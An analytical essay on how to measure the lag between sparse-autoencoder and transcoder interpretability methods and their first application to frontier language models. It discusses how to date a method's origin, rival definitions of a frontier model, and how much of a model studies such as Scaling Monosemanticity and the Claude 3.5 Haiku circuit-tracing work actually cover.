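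If earlier work must study the same object, namely the activations of a trained transformer, then work on photographs, word vectors and synthetic data doesn't count, and the earliest work that does is by Yun and colleagues. A narrower criterion would require activations from the same part of the model. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream, as did Cunningham and colleagues. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, used the MLP, so the narrower criterion would exclude it, although the eight-month figure starts from that paper.

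The same-purpose test depends most on wording. If the purpose is to understand what a network represents, the work by Yun and colleagues passes, and the work by Arora and colleagues arguably does too. If the purpose is to resolve superposition so that researchers can work out how a model computes its outputs, the method's history starts in 2022. Authors also describe their purposes to suit their audience, so a group that wanted a visualization tool in 2021 might have described the same experiment in terms of superposition a year later.

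| Work | Objective | Object | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996–97 | Similar, no encoder | Photographs | Model vision |
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Similar, with a fixed limit on active elements | Word vectors | Explain words with several meanings |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Same penalty, no encoder | All layers of BERT | Visualize what a transformer represents |
| Sharkey and colleagues, December 2022 | Same | Synthetic data; inconclusive on a six-layer model | Resolve superposition |
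| Sharkey and colleagues, April 2023 | Same | Six-layer model of width 16 | Resolve superposition |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Same | Mainly the residual streams of two Pythia models | Resolve superposition |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Same | MLP of a one-layer transformer | Resolve superposition |

If earlier work counts as the same method whenever its objective is loosely similar, the start event moves back to the 1990s and the lag grows to more than 27 years. Transformers did not exist for most of that time, so the lag is a poor measure of how quickly interpretability researchers scale up their methods.

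A strict reading has the opposite problem, because almost every technical change creates a new method. A TopK SAE, for example, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations for each input. OpenAI introduced it to language-model interpretability in a 2024 paper that included results on GPT-4, so counting it as a new method gives a lag of zero. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. If that also makes it a new method, a laboratory that has spent years learning to train SAEs on large models can apply a transcoder to its newest model almost immediately, and the lag won't include those years of preparation.

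TopK can also produce an error in the other direction. Bricken and colleagues cite 2013 work by Makhzani and Frey that used TopK in autoencoders. Arora and colleagues limited each word to five elements, which is much the same constraint without the encoder. So the lag for TopK SAEs could be zero or more than a decade, depending on whether the strict reader also requires the same object of study.

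### Oxygen and the case for a convention

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that searching for a single date of discovery can be a mistake. His main example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) was oxygen, which he had discussed more fully in *Science* that June. Carl Wilhelm Scheele prepared the gas independently but published after Joseph Priestley. Priestley collected it in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, then decided in 1775 that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance chemists then believed burning released. Antoine Lavoisier later recognised it as a distinct gas, but he also thought it contained a "principle of acidity", an idea later chemists rejected.

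Kuhn thought that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and that this takes time. Handling an impure sample can't be enough, because then anyone who had bottled air would have discovered oxygen. Requiring a correct theory would date the discovery to well into the nineteenth century, long after chemists were using oxygen routinely. He was willing to place it between about 1774 and 1777, but considered any more exact date arbitrary.

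The December 2022 report fits this description fairly well. Sharkey and colleagues had trained SAEs on a real language model and may have found some of its features, but they could not tell whether they had. The analogy to Priestley is weaker in another respect, because people design methods. A reader can check whether a document specifies a method's loss and architecture, but nobody could have checked Priestley's notes against a specification of oxygen.

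People can measure a lag without identifying the true moment of discovery, if there is one, as long as they state their rule for the start date and apply it consistently. This answers Kuhn's philosophical objection, but the choice of rule can still dominate the result when the lag is short. An uncertainty of three years would hardly matter in a lag of a century. For SAEs, nearly 13 months passed between the proposal and *Towards Monosemanticity*, which is longer than the eight-month lag people quote.

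Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) used such a convention in *Who is leading in AI?*, a study by the research organisation Epoch. They compared companies partly by how often the ten largest publicly documented language models used each company's innovations. They took the origin of each innovation to be the earliest publication, including preprints, that appeared to introduce it and that they could reach by following citations from a survey of the field or from one of the ten models' papers.

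The rule still left some difficult cases, such as pre-normalization, a change to the order of steps inside a transformer layer. The paper for one large model credited GPT-2 and BERT, but Cottier and colleagues found no explicit mention of it in the BERT paper. The GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on computer vision, which they excluded because it used a different architecture. They chose the earliest application to a transformer that they could find. They dropped weight decay, a standard training technique, because its origin could date back as far as a statistical method from 1943.

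Cottier and colleagues warn that their choices of innovations, origins and models are "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to interpret the results with particular caution. Removing one disputed innovation, prompting for in-context learning, would have swapped the ranks of OpenAI and Meta. Their broad conclusion would have held, because Google would still have been among the leaders.

Citations connect *Scaling Monosemanticity* to every work in the table, so Epoch's rule alone would not exclude any of them. By the same reasoning as for pre-normalization, dictionary learning on transformers would date to the work of Yun and colleagues in March 2021. If the innovation is specifically the SAE, it would date to the December 2022 report, since the rule is based on who introduced an idea and does not require it to have worked.

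When the lag ends with a working application, a better convention is to require earlier work to pass all three tests and report a positive result. The objective should include an encoder but allow changes of scale, the object can be any activations of a trained transformer, and the purpose should be to resolve superposition. This convention dates the method to April 30, 2023, or to July 17 for readers who want a baseline. Anyone reporting a lag from either date should also name Yun and colleagues as the nearest work excluded, because a reader who considers the encoder a minor detail would start the count more than two years earlier.

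## Which model counts as frontier on a given date

A method's lag ends when someone first applies it to a frontier model, so the end date depends on which models count as frontier. The term has no agreed definition. Lawmakers have set thresholds at fixed amounts of training computation, analysts rank models by computation or test scores, and companies tend to use the term for the models they sell.

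Four studies are useful for testing the rival rules, because each could plausibly end a lag for some method. In July 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that the company had described in March 2022. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on May 21, 2024. OpenAI's paper on TopK SAEs, with results on GPT-4, followed on June 6. On March 27, 2025, Anthropic published a study that traced steps of computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

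### Thresholds and rankings based on compute

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra obligations, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in total. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold is a proxy for a comparison that is harder to make. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model should not count.

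California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A fixed threshold needs only one number per model, but developers of proprietary models rarely publish it. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, estimates $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations for GPT-4 and gives no figure for Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chinchilla is easier, because DeepMind disclosed that it had trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives

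$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

That is about 6 percent of the European threshold.

Even with good estimates, ranking models by training compute can give a different order from ranking them by capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it came out in August 2025, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, below California's threshold. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 had exceeded that threshold earlier in the year without leading the index. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scores about the same as GPT-5 and falls just short of the European threshold, at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$.

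A model that passes a fixed threshold also stays above it, however far it falls behind newer models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed the European threshold in July 2024, but by mid-2026 it was 32 points behind the best model on the index.

Ranking models by compute avoids this problem. In its work on compute trends, Epoch has called a model frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at release. The cutoff rises as training runs grow, and the rule works for years when nobody had reached $10^{25}$. However, it requires compute estimates for every serious rival and for the model itself. The Epoch table has no compute figure for Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o, both of which led the index in the spring of 2024. A top ten compiled from the known figures would omit them and include smaller models instead.

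### The record on a capability index

The ECI makes it possible to compare models without knowing how their developers trained them. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that gives the score to expect from a model of a given general capability. The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped, and can be written as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting all the curves together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between scores mean anything.

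Under the strictest rule based on the index, a model is frontier only while it has the highest score among public models. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took the lead, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Many of those changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-4o took the record on May 13, 2024 with a score of 128.78, and the interval around that score runs from 125.93 to 132.66. The previous leader, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.57, which is within that interval.

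The record can also change when Epoch updates its data. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI published a table with its article on GPT-4's lead, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates to early July. In that table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.00. GPT-5.5 Pro came out first, so by this table Claude Fable 5 never held the record. The rule therefore requires citing both a date and an edition of the index. All scores below come from the July 2026 table.

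A model without a score cannot hold the record. The table has no score for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023. If that version was better than GPT-4, GPT-4's lead lasted about eight months instead of a year.

Different versions of one model can also have different scores. The table lists 125.82 for the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and 121.73 for the June 2023 snapshot, with overlapping intervals. OpenAI's SAE paper calls its model only "GPT-4", so the model was either 2.96 or 7.05 points below the record on the day the paper appeared, depending on the snapshot. Different reasoning settings share a single score, so a study that ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would still be assigned the full 150.

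### Temporal lag and tier lag

In their "Frontier Lag" audit, Gringras and Salahshoor measure how far each paper's best model falls below the record as of the day of the test. They collected 112,303 entries from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, and used a language model to pick out the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task.

A model can trail the record because it is old or because it was never its developer's best, and the audit tries to separate these causes. It looks for a stronger sibling, meaning a model of the same family with a higher ECI that was available by the test date and came out within 90 days of the tested model. If there is one, the gap splits in two:

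$$\underbrace{C_{\text{best}}-C_{\text{tested}}}_{\text{gap}}=\underbrace{(C_{\text{best}}-C_{\text{sibling}})}_{\text{temporal lag}}+\underbrace{(C_{\text{sibling}}-C_{\text{tested}})}_{\text{tier lag}}$$

One of the audit's examples is a paper that tests Claude 3 Sonnet when Claude 3 Opus is available. Anthropic released both models on the same day, so a measure based on age alone would treat them as equally current, but Sonnet scores 119.69 and Opus 126.86. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared eight days after GPT-4o became the highest-scoring model. Claude 3 Sonnet then trailed GPT-4o by 9.09 points, of which 7.17 were tier lag that had existed since Sonnet's release and 1.92 were temporal lag.

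Most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap was temporal lag. Two days before the study came out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.92, 17.47 points above Haiku. Haiku's strongest sibling within the window was the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so 6.89 points of the gap were tier lag and 10.58 were temporal lag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also available by then and scored higher, but Anthropic had released it 125 days after Haiku, outside the window.

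The name "temporal lag" can mislead, because the measure also includes the gap between a weaker developer and a stronger one. When a model has no stronger sibling, the audit counts its whole gap as temporal lag. For example, Mistral released Mistral Large on February 26, 2024, when GPT-4 still held the record. Mistral Large scored 120.85, so its temporal lag that day would have been 4.97 points, although it was almost a year newer than GPT-4.

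Tier lag depends heavily on the 90-day window. The audit found a stronger sibling in 4,014 papers, with a median tier lag of 12.63 points. In 2,588 of them, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 and GPT-4 from March 2023, whose dates in the audit's data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier. Correcting that date puts the pair outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54. It also seems odd to call these two models tiers of one generation, since GPT-3.5 was the older line.

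### What the audit's two medians measure

Gringras and Salahshoor report an overall median gap of 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, about 17 percent of which had tested the record holder itself. The median is 3.52 points for the 746 papers with a stated test date. The two groups differ in more than the quality of their dates, so the lower figure does not establish that the true gap is about a third of the overall median.

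Gringras and Salahshoor searched for test dates in full texts, which they could obtain for only a quarter of the papers. That quarter has a larger share of papers from 2023 and 2024 than the full set. The gap has grown by about 4 points with each year of publication, so a sample with more older papers should have a smaller median gap anyway. Within that quarter, 28 percent of medical papers state a test date, compared with only 5 percent of coding papers. Papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also state a test date more often than papers on other models.

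The assumed delay of 180 days could account for some of the difference. If the real delay was longer, the audit compared many papers with models that did not exist when the researchers ran their tests. Assuming a full year instead brings the larger group's median close to 3.52, but this does not show that the typical delay is a year, because differences between the groups could produce the same match. Applying the 180-day assumption to the 746 papers and measuring how far their median moves from 3.52 could separate the two explanations.

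Many papers also don't specify which model version they tested. The audit treats an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Choosing the version by the paper's date instead lowers the overall median to 9.01. Under the audit's convention for names without a version, OpenAI's "GPT-4" would be the March 2023 version, which gives the smaller of the two possible gaps.

Interpretability studies of very large models are few enough to check individually, so nobody needs to assume a uniform delay for them. The audit's practice of reporting how far a model was below the record, and breaking that gap into its parts, still applies. Saying that Claude 3 Sonnet was 9 points below the record, 7 of them because of its tier, is more informative than calling it frontier or not.

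### A band below the record

Calculating a lag requires a yes-or-no decision about whether a model counts as frontier, and its distance from the frontier can settle that if there is a cut-off. Gringras and Salahshoor count a paper as failing on capability if its gap is 12 points or more. They based this cut-off on the average difference between successive generations in four pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The individual differences ranged from 9.92 to 16.30, and they also tried cut-offs from 8 to 20.

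A 12-point band is too generous as a definition of frontier, though it was not proposed as one. The record score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the band admits models about a year behind. On May 21, 2024, it would have included Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters and scored 116.79, 11.99 points below GPT-4o.

A band of five points works better for that date. It includes the models that most people following the field would probably have named as frontier: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and the first version of GPT-4. It excludes Claude 3 Sonnet. But the band is narrower than GPT-4o's uncertainty interval, so a model near the edge could easily move in or out in the next edition of the table.

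Any band requires scores for both the model and the record holder, and its reliability depends on the index. Epoch warns that specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own domain. Indices can also disagree. When the audit replaced the ECI with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the median tier lag fell to zero.

### Product tiers and open weights

Under a simpler rule, a model counts as frontier if it is in its developer's top product tier. This can be determined from the developer's description, without benchmarks or compute estimates. Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle model of three and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the smallest of its series, so neither qualifies.

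Tier is a poor test because it ranks a model only against its developer's other models. Mistral Large was its developer's top model in the spring of 2024 and would qualify as frontier, although it scored only about one point higher than Claude 3 Sonnet. A higher-tier model is also not always more capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the ECI record in June 2024, when Anthropic's largest model was still Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day that September, and the smaller model, o1-mini, has the slightly higher score.

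Under the last rule, the frontier model is the best one whose weights anyone can download. This is practical because outsiders can apply a method to such a model without waiting for the developer's permission or announcement. But anyone using the rule must decide which licences qualify, since Epoch AI distinguishes unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial open weights.

The best open model is usually some way behind the record, but it can still be stronger than the proprietary model in a well-known study. Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024, and its score of 122.47 is 2.78 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet's. A university group that trained SAEs on Llama 3 70B that May would have had the stronger model by this measure, though the two scores' intervals overlap. The rule excludes all four test models because none has open weights. It seems best suited to measuring a separate lag: how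 quickly outside researchers apply a method to the best model available to them.

### Verdicts on four models

The grid applies each rule on the day the study appeared, except that the compute ranking always refers to a model's release.

| Rule | Chinchilla, July 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, May 21, 2024 | GPT-4, June 6, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 27, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10^{25}$ operations | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
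| More than $10^{26}$ operations | No | Unknown, probably no | No | Unknown, probably no |
| Ten largest by compute at release | Probably yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| ECI record | No score, almost certainly no | No, 9.09 below | No, 2.96 or 7.05 below | No, 17.47 below |
| Within 5 points of the record | No score, probably no | No | Depends on the snapshot | No |
| Within 12 points of the record | No score, borderline | Yes | Yes | No |
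| Developer's top product tier | No, never a product | No, middle tier | No longer | No, smallest |
| Best open-weight model | No | No | No | No |

The "probably no" entries for the two Claude models are based on Epoch's speculative estimate of $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One is a weaker predecessor and the other is a smaller model in the same family, so neither is likely to have used four times as many operations.

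Chinchilla has no ECI score, so this estimate is rougher and relies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. DeepMind reported 67.5 percent for Chinchilla, and Meta reported 68.9 percent for Llama 2 70B, which has an ECI of 113.21. If Chinchilla's ECI is similar, the model was between 12 and 13 points below GPT-4 in July 2023. One benchmark is weak evidence for a comparison that depends on less than a point, so the grid lists Chinchilla only as "borderline".

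None of the four models held the record when its study came out, so under the strictest rule none of these studies ends a lag, and a method's lag stays censored unless another study qualifies. GPT-4 has the best claim under most of the other rules. Claude 3 Sonnet clearly passes only the 12-point band, which would also have admitted phi-3-mini, so "production model" describes it more accurately than "frontier model". Claude 3.5 Haiku has an even weaker claim, because nobody outside Anthropic can apply the compute rules to it and it fails all the others.

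### Experiment, publication or release

The frontier changes every few weeks, so it has to be measured on a specific date. The audit uses the date of the test, which suits its purpose of checking whether researchers used the best model available to them. Interpretability teams seldom report that date, and their work may spread over months. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the choice of date makes little difference. The model trailed the frontier by 7.17 points when Anthropic released it, 7.88 from April 9, when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo came out, and 9.09 after the release of GPT-4o.

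The choice of date matters more for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was inside the 12-point band at release but well outside it when the study appeared. In October 2024, Haiku trailed the record holder, o1-mini, by 9.11 points. The gap had grown to 15.29 points by the time the study was nearly ready, and it reached 17.47 when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out two days before publication.

The publication date is the easiest to verify, and it also marks the end of the lag. But judging whether a model is frontier on that date would count slow research against a method twice, because the extra months lengthen the lag and may also disqualify the model. Combined with the record rule, this would be unreasonable, because a team would have about seven weeks to choose the leading model, collect activations, train and check its SAEs, and publish before another model took the lead.

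Judging a model against the frontier on its release day avoids that problem, because its status then depends only on what else was available when it came out. The release day still needs a definition. Epoch AI lists o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a score of 147.10, a publication date of December 20, 2024 and a release date of April 16, 2025. If announcements counted, o3 would have taken the record from o1 after 15 days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have held it in March 2025. It seems better to count a model from the day the public can use it, since outsiders cannot check its score before then.

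### Whether a former frontier model still counts

A drawback of the release-day reading is that a model once at the frontier always counts as frontier. A study of the first GPT-4 in July 2026 would count as an application to a frontier model, although by then GPT-4 was 35 points below the record.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the models used in medical studies both by age and by how many generations they were behind the frontier. The two measures ranked types of study in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.72, but an individual model can be newer than another and still be further behind the frontier. GPT-4 was 450 days old when OpenAI's SAE paper appeared and may have been less than 3 points behind the record. Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 156 days old, was more than 17 points behind. The record rose by only 3 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 16 in the next ten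 and a half months.

Whether a former leader should count depends on how the lag will be used. In June 2024, GPT-4 was still a good test of whether a method works at the largest scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took the record two weeks later, had used only about 30 percent more training compute than GPT-4, by Epoch's estimates. GPT-4 was a weaker test of whether researchers could inspect the systems people were using at the time, since OpenAI had already replaced it as its flagship.

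A reasonable default is to count a model as frontier if it was within 5 points of the ECI record when it was released and is still within 12 when the study appears. The first condition checks that the model was ever at the frontier, and the second excludes it after about a generation. GPT-4 qualifies in June 2024 whichever snapshot OpenAI used. The March 2023 version would have stopped qualifying on December 17, 2024, when o1 came out. Claude 3.5 Haiku fails both conditions. For models as old as Chinchilla, the compute ranking has to replace the first condition because the index has too few scores from before GPT-4.

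Both cut-offs are conventions, and the result for the best-known case depends on the narrower one. Claude 3 Sonnet misses that cut-off by 2.17 points, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* would end the lag if the release band were 8 points. Anyone who uses the wider band should report the 7.17 points of tier lag with the result, because a reader may care that Anthropic was already selling a stronger model.

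## How much of the model a method must cover

Whether an application ends a lag depends on its coverage, meaning how much of a model's sites, activity or behaviour it accounts for. GPT-4 counts as a frontier model in June 2024 under the default rule, but OpenAI's researchers trained their SAE on only one of its layers. Anthropic also studied one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It later studied every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but part of the computation remained unexplained.

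Coverage has at least four axes, and an application can do well on one and badly on another:

- Sites are the layers and components that the method examines. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately, so a single layer offers several sites.
- Fidelity is how closely the method's reconstruction matches the real activations, or how well the model still works when the reconstruction replaces them.
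- Concepts are the things a model can represent, and coverage here is the share of them for which the method finds a feature.
- Prompts are the inputs to the model, and coverage here is the share on which researchers can explain what the model did.

There are two common measures of fidelity. Variance explained compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

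$$\text{variance explained} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The other measure, loss recovered, requires running the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. Here $L$ is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

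$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when every activation at the site is set to zero. The two measures can give conflicting results, because an SAE may reproduce most of the variance and still miss a small component that the next token depends on.

### Claude 3 Sonnet: one layer and three dictionaries

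Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for training their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features. They also wanted to reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. An SAE on the residual stream receives the pieces from all earlier layers together, but not any that later layers add. They consider this problem very fundamental.

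*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports results for three sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. But many features were dead, meaning they never activated across a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. The largest SAE therefore had about eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones.

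Templeton and colleagues tested coverage of concepts by giving the model a phrase naming a concept and taking the five features most active on the phrase's last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them.

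Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. But the test understates what an SAE captures, because several features can identify a concept together, as features for large non-capital cities and for New York State would for New York City.

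The training text also lacked images and conversations in the format that Anthropic uses to turn the model into an assistant. Many features responded to images anyway, which suggests that these omissions matter less than one might expect.

Templeton and colleagues did not claim to have decomposed the model. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the layer they studied. They wrote that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They also noted that features do not explain how attention works, and that they had no ground truth for judging an SAE.

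### GPT-4: two very different fidelity figures

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it was specialised for predicting the next token. They trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens.

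Only 7 percent of this SAE's features were dead. Gao and colleagues credit two changes: they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a second loss that trained dead features to reduce the remaining error. Dictionary size alone is a poor guide to coverage, since this SAE had about 15 million live features, more than the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with a dictionary twice as large.

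Gao and colleagues report in a footnote that the SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, and they argue that this figure is misleading. It is measured against setting the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4's normal loss is 2.0 and that zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0. Recovering 98.2 percent of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. Because loss falls slowly as training compute grows, lowering it from 2.18 to 2.0 can take a great deal of compute.

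They preferred to measure the pretraining compute needed to produce a model with the same loss. With the SAE's reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, below the European threshold that GPT-4 exceeds.

The compute measure seems better for judging coverage because it relates the damage to something people care about. But the 10 percent figure does not mean that the SAE captures 10 percent of GPT-4, or that researchers understand that much of it. All the other layers were still running normally, and the features could preserve performance even if nobody could interpret them. Outsiders also can't check the figure without OpenAI's data on how loss changed with compute across the GPT-4 family.

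A larger dictionary may not close the gap either. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a GPT-4 SAE leaves unexplained, given its number of features $n$ and the number active on each token $k$:

$$e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 16 million features and 128 active at a time, the first term is about 5 percent and the second about 18 percent. If the formula holds at larger sizes, an SAE of this kind with 128 active features could explain at most about 82 percent of the variance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remainder could be unstructured noise or some other structure. If it is noise, it would make no sense to require 100 percent fidelity.

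They judged that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations from their SAE did not yet have a single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku: every layer, without attention patterns

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method that covers many sites at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, the predicted output is

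$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ determines what they contribute at layer $\ell$. A feature that the model spreads over several layers can then appear once instead of many times.

The Haiku transcoder had 30 million features across all layers, fewer than the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE had for one site. An average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error averaged 21.7 percent across layers. This error is not directly comparable to the 35 percent of variance that the Sonnet SAEs might leave unexplained, because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output, while an SAE reconstructs its own input.

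Ameisen and colleagues also report that when their features replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same in about 50 percent of cases. This figure should not be quoted for Haiku, because the small model's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, roughly half of Haiku's. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text.

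To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors by adding "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence of coverage. A better indication is how much of the output traces back through features rather than error nodes. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' stricter score for this was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

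Copying the attention patterns leaves a large gap, because the resulting graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the answer "B" came from a feature active on the correct option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

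Error nodes can hide just as much. When a user disguised a request for malware with erratic capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace where those features came from.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this hard to quantify. They chose the prompts themselves, so the success rate in ordinary use might be higher or lower. Even in the successful cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic also claimed only to shed light on "a part of what happens" when Claude responds.

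Failure to find something can be ambiguous too. Lindsey and colleagues studied a set of poems and, in about half of them, found features for a rhyming word before the model began the line that ended with it. For the other half, they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed such features or the model had not planned ahead.

A larger dictionary may capture more of the model's computation but split general concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew.

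A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different mechanism from the one the model uses, even when its reconstruction is perfect on the test data. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew significantly over further layers.

### Open models with dictionaries at every layer

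Researchers have covered far more sites in smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, released in August 2024, provides SAEs for all layers and sub-layers of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only for selected layers of the 27B model. Full coverage was therefore available within three months of the Claude 3 Sonnet study for models far from the frontier.

The suite also includes transcoders for the 2B model. At the same sparsity, inserting them raised the model's loss more than inserting SAEs trained on the MLP outputs did. The researchers considered several explanations, including implementation errors and transcoders scaling less well than SAEs. Two suites that cover the same MLPs can therefore differ in fidelity because they use different kinds of dictionary.

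*Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extends coverage to every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released it on December 19, 2025 and advertised "full coverage at scale". The largest of these models is still less than half the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described more than three years earlier.

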